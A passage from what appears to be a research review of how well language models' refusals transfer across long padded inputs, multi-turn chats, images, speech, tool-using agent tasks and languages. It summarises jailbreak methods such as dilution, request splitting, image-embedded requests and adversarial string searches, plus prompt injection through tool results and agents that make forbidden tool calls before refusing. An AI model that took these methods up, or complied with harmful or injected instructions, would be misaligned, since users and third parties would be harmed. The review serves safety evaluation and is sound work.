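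By contrast, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose, which looks like an improvement in safety, but its score on harmless tasks halved over the same range. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals had causes other than safety training. A model that can't find its instructions might reply that it is unable to help, and a judge model could easily label that a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its performance continued to fall. Subtracting the refusal rate on equally padded harmless tasks, as Aziz and colleagues do in their combined measure, would partly separate refusals caused by safety training from refusals with other causes.

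DeepSeek-V3.1's results are easier to interpret because its abilities held up best, and it could still do most of the harmless tasks. Its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused slightly less often.

The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks fell least when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast did better when the padding came before the task, probably because the instructions were then closer to where the model began work. Random tokens after the task are therefore a harsh test. They are also artificial, because an agent that has been working for hours has a context full of code and tool output, which the study didn't include.

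Some refusals came only after the model had used at least one tool. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but their share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A simple refusal rate counts them as successes, even though the model may already have gathered information or taken an action that contributes to the harm.

### Length and dilution

In ordinary chat, padding seems to do the most damage when combined with other pressures. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with up to 128,000 tokens of added text before each request. Compliance depended mainly on the total length. The pattern was much the same whether the added text contained few or many examples, and harmless or meaningless filler was often as effective as harmful examples.

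But most of these runs also opened with an instruction meant to weaken refusal. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly kept refusing until the input approached their maximum length. Over most of its range, length therefore seems to matter only when the instruction also targets refusal, so a test that adds padding to ordinary requests would miss most of the effect.

Padding makes an input longer, and it also makes the harmful part a smaller share of the whole. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated these two effects in 15 safety filters. In one set of inputs they surrounded a harmful passage with Wikipedia text. In the other they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the input, so that length increased without any dilution. The figures are the share of harmful inputs that the filters caught:

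| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage among harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Harmful passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

Dilution accounts for most of the loss, but a sizeable loss remains without it. In six of the filters, deleting everything except the harmful passage raised the detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only if the harmful passage was kept. The best repair, which required no training, split long inputs into chunks that the filter checked separately. It improved the six filters' average performance by 22%.

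A filter has to judge everything in its input, whereas a chat model mainly has to respond to the request, so the experiment's numbers may not hold for refusal. The experiment still shows that "longer" can mean two things, and reporting only the token count in a padding test doesn't distinguish them.

### Documents that bear on the request

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tested a more realistic kind of long input. They had people collect web documents on sensitive subjects and write a risky request to go with each one, for a total of 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words. They ran 16 models with and without the documents. All 16 gave fewer safe replies with them:

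| Model | Request alone | Request with document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

The scoring exaggerates these drops. Lu and colleagues put the request once before the document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both replies were safe. If the document had no effect and the two replies were independent, GPT-4o would still have a 73.7% chance of a safe reply each time, but its score would be 0.737², or 54%. The scoring rule alone could account for about 19 of GPT-4o's 33 lost points. It could also lower Llama-3.1-8B's score to 55%, but the model's actual score was 42 points below that.

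To find out what caused the remaining drop, Lu and colleagues paired 400 of the requests with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document, and about equally safe with random words and an unrelated document. They then took 200 requests with very long documents and varied how much of the document they included, starting with the most relevant paragraphs. Safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and hardly changed after that for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but kept falling as the text grew for the Llama 3.1 models.

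Relevance seems to matter more than length for the GPT models, while the Llama models are also sensitive to length. The effect of length on refusal may therefore differ between models, even those of the same generation. These are all 2024 models, and the rates themselves are out of date.

An unrelated project with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), uses multiple-choice questions averaging 41,900 tokens. The options typically include a safe answer and one answer each for a model that misunderstood the task, couldn't find the information, or noticed the risk but answered unsafely. This format separates confusion from unsafe behaviour, which AgentHarm's refusal rate doesn't do, but picking a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one.

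### Requests that the model has to piece together

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), most inputs never state the harmful request. The researchers took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and had a language model break each one into incomplete statements. They scattered these statements through book text and ended every input with the same neutral question asking the model to combine the information. For comparison, one version stated the whole request in one place. The inputs had no book text, 16,000 tokens or 64,000 tokens, which made 1,200 test cases for each of 15 models.

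A judge model rated how fully each reply carried out the original request, from 1 to 5. The safety ratio is the share of replies that scored below 5. It's not a refusal rate, since a vague or incomplete answer also counts as safe. These are the averages for the 15 models:

| How the request appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
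| Two statements to combine | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| A chain of three statements | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four statements with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Most of the gap between stated and inferred requests was present without any padding. On average, the gap was 44.4 points with no book text (95% confidence interval 40.4 to 48.4) and 52.6 points at both 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The study therefore mainly tests inference, because splitting up a request not only changes its form but also requires the model to infer an unstated purpose. That purpose wasn't perfectly hidden, since 54% of the sets of statements included at least one that hinted at harm. GPT-oss-20b correctly pieced together 95% to 100% of comparable harmless requests, so confusion probably explains few of its safe replies. When the same model reasoned only briefly about harmful requests in the 16,000-token inputs, 73%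 of its replies combined the statements without identifying the result as harmful.

The fully stated requests are the closest thing here to a padding test. Refusal held up well except in Gemini 3 Flash, where it fell from 100% to 55% at 64,000 tokens. The other 14 models averaged 97.4% at that length. However, a model could also score as safe by missing the request in the book text. GPT-oss-20b found only 75% of the harmless requests at 64,000 tokens, compared with 95% without book text.

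Adding book text affected models very differently when they had to infer the request. Averaged over the three kinds of inference, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio fell from 91% with no book text to 40% at 64,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell only from 75% to 71%, and Qwen3-Next's rose from 44% to 60%.

At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio rose with reasoning effort, from 12% at low to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Extra safety training also helped a smaller reasoning model. One method raised its average on inferred requests from 34% to 82%, and another raised it to 55%. But over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with the first method and to 36.4% with the second. The model had become more cautious in general, so the gain is weak evidence that it had learned to recognize inferred harm.

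### The same request in one turn and in several

Splitting a message across several turns can leave its words almost unchanged. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) wrote harmful prompts to send either whole or in parts. They labelled 382 test cases by hand across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The models complied with 21.0% of the prompts sent whole and 24.1% of those sent in parts.

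The two formats had similar success rates across the eight models, but many prompts worked in only one format. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only in parts and 8.3% only as a whole. For GPT-3.5, none worked only in parts and 33.3% worked only as a whole. A developer who tested Claude 3 Opus only with single messages would therefore have missed many of its failures.

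Gibbs and colleagues also disguised every prompt with substitute words, because plain prompts almost never worked. Their result therefore applies to turn count combined with an encoding. Models often failed to understand the disguised prompts. When they did understand, they complied with 28.7% of whole prompts and 36.1% of prompts given in parts, a wider gap than in the full set.

Most other comparisons let the content change along with the number of turns. *SAGE* (2025) used the same harmful ideas for single messages and for conversations, in which a second model played a user who gradually became more direct. Across seven models, the rate of unsafe results rose from 3.39% for single messages to 6.69% for conversations, while refusal rates stayed similar. Repeated attempts could explain the increase, as they inflated the rates in the past-tense study. If *SAGE* counts a conversation as unsafe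 whenever any reply in it is unsafe, two independent replies with a 3.39% risk each would give a rate of 6.7%.

*MultiBreak* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with compliance up by as much as 44.8% when harmful requests became six-turn conversations. That figure comes from the five categories of harm in which single messages had worked least well. Compliance in categories chosen this way would tend to rise in a second test anyway, because some of them had low compliance partly by chance. The single messages also came from a different prompt-writing system than the conversations did. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method may succeed more often simply because it makes more attempts or tries more strategies.

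In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. *SafeMT* (2025) found that models that take both images and text gave more harmful replies in longer dialogues, and that reminding them of the safety policy during the conversation helped. Neither result isolates the effect of turn count, because later turns also add new material.

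*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, generates 1,300 role-play dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns, so that every length covers the same set of harmful behaviours. But pressure can still vary with length, because a simulated user can apply more of it in seven turns than in one.

Single-message tests can't replace conversation tests for comparing models, even if the average effect of turns is modest, because their rankings can differ. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), scores on single messages and on conversations had a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single messages and first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

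Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing. Anthropic may train on multi-turn examples, in which case the result doesn't show that training on single messages transfers to longer conversations.

### What the earlier turns contain

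Two studies suggest that multi-turn attacks can work without much of the conversation's structure. *M2S* (2025) found that harmful conversations condensed into a single message were often at least as effective as the originals. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about the last half of the user's messages was enough to achieve the same result as the full conversation. The earlier messages may still have helped the attacker discover what to ask.

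*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* contains a better-controlled test on current models. It put exactly the same final request to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, either alone or after one earlier exchange. There were 60 requests, each asking for a critical opinion about a type of institution, and ten runs of every version. These are the compliance rates for three of the models:

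| Earlier exchange | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 29.8% | 24.7% |
| A factual question, answered | 10.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| A more extreme version of the request, usually refused | 65.8% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Asking a harmless factual question on the same subject first lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points. If extra turns wore down refusal by themselves, compliance should have risen. The effect of an earlier refused request depended on the model and the request. When the earlier request was extreme but unrelated, Opus 5's compliance rose by 16.8 points and Haiku 4.5's fell by 30.5. Every version with an earlier exchange had two turns, so turn count can't explain why some raised compliance and others lowered it.

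The requests were mild, and a model could reasonably answer many of them, so lower compliance here isn't necessarily safer. The increase for Opus 5 also didn't extend to more typical refusals. Asking for a more extreme version first didn't significantly raise any model's compliance on requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused.

These results give little reason to think that turn count has a consistent effect of its own. The content of earlier turns can greatly raise or lower refusal rates, and the test by Gibbs and colleagues, which matched content most closely, found an average difference of three points. But none of these tests varies turn count and total length independently. A test could do this by presenting the same text as one message and as several, with the model's intermediate replies held fixed and included in both versions. Harmless requests in the same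 formats would show whether any change in refusal was specific to harmful ones.

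## Tests that change the modality or place the request in a tool-using task

Padding and extra turns lengthen the text a model receives, while an image or a recording changes the kind of input. In a tool-using task, the model can send emails or move money as well as write.

### How images and sound reach a language model

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To build a model that can handle images, developers often attach an encoder to an already trained language model. The encoder is a second network that converts an image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes together with the vectors for the surrounding text. Many speech models have a similar encoder for sound.

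Most refusal examples are text, so a model of this kind has mainly learned to refuse in response to vectors that come from words. It is more likely to refuse a request that comes through an encoder if it handles the encoder's vectors in a similar way. Some newer models are trained on text and images together from the start, which may make them handle the two more similarly.

The harm in such a request may be clear from one modality alone, as when an image contains the full request as printed words. It may also be clear only from the text and image together, as when a question that would be harmless with most pictures becomes harmful with a particular one.

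### Requests in images

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities on ten open models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They combined 472 harmful requests with several types of image and question to make about 11,300 inputs per model. GPT-4o labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer. In the table of refusal rates, the neutral question asks about whatever the image contains, and the unrelated question is harmless and has nothing to do with the image.

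| Model | Harmful text, no image | Neutral question, harmful words in image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Unrelated question, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning version | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% | 17.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% | 5.5% |
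| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% | 3.5% |
| Average of all ten models | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% | 18.0% |

Moving the words into an image lowered refusal by only about five points on average, and two models refused slightly more often. When the harm depended on combining the question with a picture, refusal fell by 27 points.

Some of that larger fall may occur because models misunderstand the picture rather than fail to refuse. A picture rarely specifies a request as exactly as a sentence does, and a model that doesn't recognize what the picture shows may describe something harmless, which the judge would still label as an answer. But poor recognition can't explain the whole fall. The reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 50.8% of these inputs and the other version refused 93.4%, though the two presumably recognize images about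 equally well.

An image can also change how often a model refuses, even if it adds no information. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of the typed requests on their own and 95.6% with a blank image attached. Over-refusal also rose when the image was harmful. The ten models refused an average of 2.6% of the unrelated questions with no image, 18.0% with a harmful picture and 29.2% with harmful words in the image. So a model that refuses a request printed in an image may be reacting partly to alarming words anywhere in the input, rather than to what the user wants.

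Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found a larger effect of printed text in three open models, where compliance rose by an average of 11.6 points when the whole instruction moved from text into an image. They also compared these images with older attacks that put only a key phrase or an illustration in the image. Averaged over all comparisons, the increase was 3.7 points for the Qwen model, 7.9 for InternVL and 9.3 for LLaVA. As with languages, these tests can't show whether the refusals came from text training or from image examples.

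An example in *Omni-SafetyBench* shows how a refusal rate can miss a safe reply. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused a harmful request in plain text. When the request was in an image, the model didn't refuse, but it started to answer and then moved on to warnings without giving anything harmful. When the input also included speech, it gave a detailed harmful answer.

### Requests in speech

Speech has a better record than images, at least in recent models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, presented the same harmful requests as text, as clear speech and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background noise. These are the refusal rates in English:

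| Model | Text | Clear speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

Refusal carried over almost completely from text to speech, and the Gemini models refused more often in speech than in text. Most of the recordings were synthetic, and Wang and colleagues discarded any clip that a transcription program got more than 5% wrong. That rule removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English clips, so the results may not hold for speech harder to understand.

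Gemini 3 Pro was better at refusing harmful requests in speech than in text, but much worse at protecting secrets. When users asked it to repeat, format or save a secret such as a card number, it disclosed the secret 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clear speech. Modality therefore doesn't have one fixed effect on safety, even within a single model.

Earlier speech models had a clearer gap for harmful requests. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that the share of requests Qwen2-Audio didn't refuse rose from 0.96% in text to 6.92% in neutral speech, and that Typhoon-audio's share rose from 56.35% to 84.23%. These figures include replies to requests that the model misheard. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences between speech and text.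 Phi4 gave more toxic replies to speech, while Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to text.

A voice also conveys information that a transcript leaves out. Wang and colleagues recorded innocent requests, such as how to use a power drill, in a child's voice. Gemini 3 Pro took the child into account in 39.5% of its replies. When the transcript stated that the speaker was a child, the safest of three text models did so in 92.5%. The same request calls for a different answer when a child makes it, so the voice is part of the content and these tests don't measure transfer across a surface feature.

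### Replies that leave little room for refusal

In all of these tests the model replies in ordinary language, where a refusal is easy to express. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead asked models to give the coordinates of things in an image. In every set of requests, every model refused less often than it did for ordinary questions about the images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 39.6% and 74.1% of the coordinate requests, depending on the test set, and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused between 3.7% and 7.7%. A system prompt telling the models to refuse dangerous requests raised refusal rates for both but didn't close the gap.

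Tool use also requires rigidly formatted output. A tool call consists of the name of a function, such as one that sends email, and the values to use with it. Other software then runs the function and returns the result to the model. A model can refuse by not making the call, but if it apologizes only after making the call, the email has already been sent.

### Harmful tasks that a user gives to an agent

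An agent should refuse a user's request to carry out a harmful task, just as it should in chat. The standard test of this is *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which starts with 110 hand-written tasks in 11 categories of harm. Varying the amount of detail and whether a hint is included brings the total to 440. Each task needs two to eight tools, often in a particular order, and all 104 tools are harmless imitations.

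The harm score measures how much of the task the agent completed, mostly through fixed checks, such as whether it called the right functions with the right values. A judge model answers only narrow questions about parts of the output, and a separate judge counts refusals. Each harmful task also has a harmless version on the same topic, which helps show whether the agent scored low on harm because it refused or because it couldn't do the task.

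Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of the tasks as similar chat requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat requests. The gap was about seven points for each of three Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, refused 88.6% of the agent tasks and 95.5% of the chat requests. The comparison used no more than 76 tasks, so a seven-point gap is about five tasks at most. The chat requests also didn't match the agent tasks exactly.

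Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the AgentHarm requests unchanged and altered the instructions and tools around them. They began with ordinary chat, then added a system prompt that encouraged tool use without supplying any tools. Next they made the tools visible but told the model to reply in prose, and finally they told it to act. These are the refusal rates for eight open models:

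| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
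| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from chat to tool use. The agent prompt alone had little effect, so describing the model as an agent doesn't seem to be the cause. Refusal rates in chat also poorly predicted those in tool use. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused 94.1% and 93.5% of requests in chat, but 9.6% and 78.0% when told to use the tools.

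The size of the fall is less certain than the table suggests, because its columns were not all scored the same way. A judge model labelled the replies in the first two columns, while for the last two Rodríguez and colleagues checked for calls to the relevant tools. Under the second method, harmful advice in prose would count as a refusal, and a harmless first search would count as compliance even if the model refused later. In chat, a model might also decline an errand because it has no way to carry it out. The chat requests written for AgentHarm avoid that last problem, and their gaps were smaller. All eight models had their reasoning modes off where possible, so the results may differ for agents that reason first.

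Among requests that Qwen3-32B refused in both chat and tool use, an automated search found character strings that overcame 92% of the refusals in tool use and 8% in chat. The search was limited to 40 steps in each setting.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a conditional measure much like Migone's for languages:

P(unsafe tool call | refusal in chat).

The study used 384 matched sets of harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. The rate was 51.9% for Qwen3-14B, 28.7% for Mistral-7B, 22.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13.2% for Gemma-3-27B and 9.8% for Command R 7B. Fixed rules classified calls as safe or unsafe and wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. The tool versions named specific tools while the chat versions didn't, so the wording changed along with the setting.

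Command R 7B's low rate is misleading because it mainly reflects how rarely the model uses its tools. The model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. A later version that is better at using tools could lose this apparent safety advantage.

A system prompt with explicit safety reminders reduced the conditional rate in all five models. It fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B and from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

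A model may make a forbidden tool call and then refuse the request in its final message. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found this behavior in all six models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. There were still 219 such cases when the system prompt reinforced safety. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used jailbreak techniques, so the results combine the effects of tools and adversarial wording. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but didn't stop the models from attempting the calls.

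Developers report lower figures for agents, and their results don't always show a gap between chat and agent tasks. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version answered 7% of harmful chat requests and 14% of AgentHarm tasks, while the non-reasoning version answered 5% and 4%. The chat requests came from xAI's own collection and weren't matched to the AgentHarm tasks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the later model refuses almost all harmful chat requests but only "most" AgentHarm requests.

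### Instructions that the user never gave

An agent also reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and any of these may contain instructions. Planting instructions there to take control of an agent is called prompt injection. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains such an instruction, the agent should ignore the instruction and summarize the email. If it refused the whole task, anyone could disable the agent by sending an email.

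xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) accordingly treats misuse by the user and hijacking by a third party as separate risks, and measures hijacking with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool-using tasks. Grok 4.1's attack success rate was 5% with reasoning and 1% without it. A low rate means that the agent seldom did what the attacker wanted. It doesn't reveal whether the agent finished the user's task.

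VoxSafeBench put the same unsafe instructions in user messages and in tool results. Models refused much less often when the instruction was in a tool result, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models have weaker safety filters for material from tools. But refusal is an awkward measure for instructions in tool results, since the ideal response is to keep working on the user's task.

Ordinary refusal training can't solve this problem, because an injected instruction may look harmless on its own. "Forward this message to the accounts team" is a normal request from a user, but it could be an attempt to steal data if it appears in a stranger's email. The model has to learn which sources' instructions to follow. Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, which *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) defines as an ordering in which higher-level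 instructions override lower-level ones when they conflict.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* used a language model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt, then used reinforcement learning to reward the trained model for resolving the conflicts correctly. The other half had no conflict, and without those prompts a model could earn the reward by always ignoring the user. *IH-Challenge* (2026) uses tasks whose answers a program can check and adds new adversarial examples during training.

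*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. The developer's system prompt outranks the settings for each user, which outrank the user's messages. Tool results rank below all of these and have no authority to give instructions. If tool text appeared in training only when it contained an attack, the model could learn to distrust all tool text. To prevent this, 70% of the preference examples without a conflict at the tool level include harmless tool text. Harmless requests serve the same purpose in refusal training.

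### Whether the source is a surface feature

Tool use is a surface feature only if the right response stays the same with and without it. This holds when the user makes the request, but not when the instruction comes from a tool:

| | From the user | Inside a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instruction | Follow it | Treat it as information and continue the task |
| Harmful instruction | Refuse | Ignore it and continue the task |

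A harmful request from a user is no more acceptable when the model has tools. The drops in refusal that Rodríguez and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues measured are therefore failures of transfer, except for any part caused by changes in scoring and wording. But an instruction calls for a different response when it appears in a tool result instead of the user's message, even if the wording is identical.

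*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds its training data on this difference. It puts one of two conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swaps them to make a second example. The preferred answer changes with the swap, so the model can't do well by using only the instructions' content. Refusal training that aims for invariance would instead pair two forms of a request with the same answer.

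Models also differ in how strongly they respond to guidance from tools. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), agents received questions for which a search had returned only irrelevant passages. Some runs included guidance not to answer, either in the prompt or in the search tool's output. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the average rate of declining to answer was 24.4% without guidance, 32.3% with guidance in the prompt and 83.7% with guidance from the tool. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the corresponding averages were 1.4%, 17.3% and 3.2%.

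Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 behaved as if they ranked instructions strictly by source, whether or not training caused this. Here that was a mistake, because the tool result was correct and the agents gave unsupported answers. Even without authority to give orders, a tool result can contain a good reason to stop. Users can also give it authority, for example by asking an agent to work through a to-do list in a file. The agent therefore has to consider what the user asked for as well as where the text came from.

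Injected text can vary in form even when its source settles who has authority. It may be in any language or encoding, in a short email or a long document, and the agent should treat it the same way each time. An average attack success rate can hide a failure on one of these forms.

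## Fine-tuning experiments that leave some inputs out

Outsiders rarely know which feature values were missing from a finished model's training data. In a fine-tuning experiment, the researchers choose the data, so they can leave out a value and directly measure how far refusal transfers to inputs that have it.

Compliance rates often differ between trained and held-out values before training starts, so the size of the fall in points can mislead. If the rate is *a* before training and *b* afterwards, the relative reduction is

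1 − *b*/*a*.

Suppose compliance falls from 20% to 2% in the trained languages and from 10% to 1% in a held-out one. Both are 90% reductions, so refusal transferred fully, even though compliance fell by 18 percentage points in the trained languages and only 9 in the held-out one.

Most of these experiments start with models that already have some refusal training, so the original developer may have covered a language that the researchers left out of their own data.

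### From 44 languages to 16 others

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran the widest language experiment. They had a model replace the words that make a request harmful with a labelled slot, such as "illicit substance", because well-trained models often refuse to translate harmful requests but will translate the harmless template that remains. The model then fills the slot directly in the new language, and a different model checks the result.

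The same template can take a harmless phrase. For example, a question about carrying a substance through airport security could name either an illegal drug or insulin. Each harmful request therefore has harmless counterparts with nearly the same wording, which the model learns to answer. Some versions also use local groups, events or institutions, because translation alone keeps those in the English text.

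Neuwinger and colleagues built the resulting collection, MSafeTemp, by expanding 2,500 English requests into variants in 44 languages. They set aside 500 of these requests, with all their variants, for testing. They built a second test from 200 other requests in 60 languages, 16 of which never appear in the training data. Fluent speakers checked samples in 11 languages and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so the over-refusal figures are probably too high.

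Before any new training, English results poorly predicted results in other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the 200 requests in English but 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). GPT-OSS-20B complied with less than 1% throughout, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless twins. The English requests kept their original wording while the translated ones had new phrases in the slots, so language may not explain the whole difference.

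Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless twins and general instruction data, and followed this with DPO. These are the compliance rates on translated requests before and after both stages:

| Model | 43 trained languages | Reduction | 16 held-out languages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 89% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 79% |
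| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 88% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 88% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 87% |

Transfer was nearly complete for Llama and a little weaker for the other two models. Many held-out languages, such as Bosnian and Galician, have close relatives in the training data (Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian, Portuguese and Spanish for Galician). But Llama's compliance in Basque, which has no known relatives, also fell from 29.2% to 1.5%.

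Some languages did worse than the averages suggest. Apertus went only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Its other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4%, so Zulu and Hausa account for most of its shortfall. Training on a related language doesn't guarantee transfer, since the training data included Swahili, a Bantu language like Zulu.

Training on a language didn't always reduce compliance in that language either. For example, Olmo's compliance in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo may have understood too little Amharic at first to give harmful answers, and then improved at Amharic faster than it learned to refuse in it. The compliance rate can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate refusals from irrelevant replies.

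Earlier refusal training by the models' developers probably doesn't explain the transfer. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained the pretrained version of Apertus, which its developers had not yet taught to follow instructions. Afterward, its compliance averaged 1.5% across the 59 languages other than English. Even if every failure had been in the 16 held-out languages, compliance in those languages would have averaged about 5.5%.

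The side effects varied by model. Over-refusal in this table is the average for harmless twins in languages other than English. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% | 61.6% → 61.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% | 67.1% → 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% | 72.0% → 63.6% |

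Part of Olmo's gain must come from general caution. Llama's average looks much better, but its over-refusal rose in two held-out languages, from 0% to 14.8% in Irish and from 0.8% to 10.7% in Basque. So at least in Basque, some of Llama's apparent transfer is also due to general caution.

Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data caused the loss in mathematics. One of their other runs supports this. When they trained the pretrained version of Olmo on the safety data alone, its GSM8K score rose from 75.4% to 80.8%.

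### From one language to eleven others

MSafeTemp's training data covers so many languages that the results can't show whether English alone would have been enough. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* with RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer.

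The experiment began with copies of Llama-3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusal. The 8B copy complied with 59.4% of the test requests on average. It was then trained with DPO on one language at a time and tested on all 12. The table shows seven of the 12 training languages, and the averages in its third column are calculated from the full grid of results.

| Training language | Compliance in that language | Average in the other 11 | Worst result |
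|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 6.2% (Latvian) |
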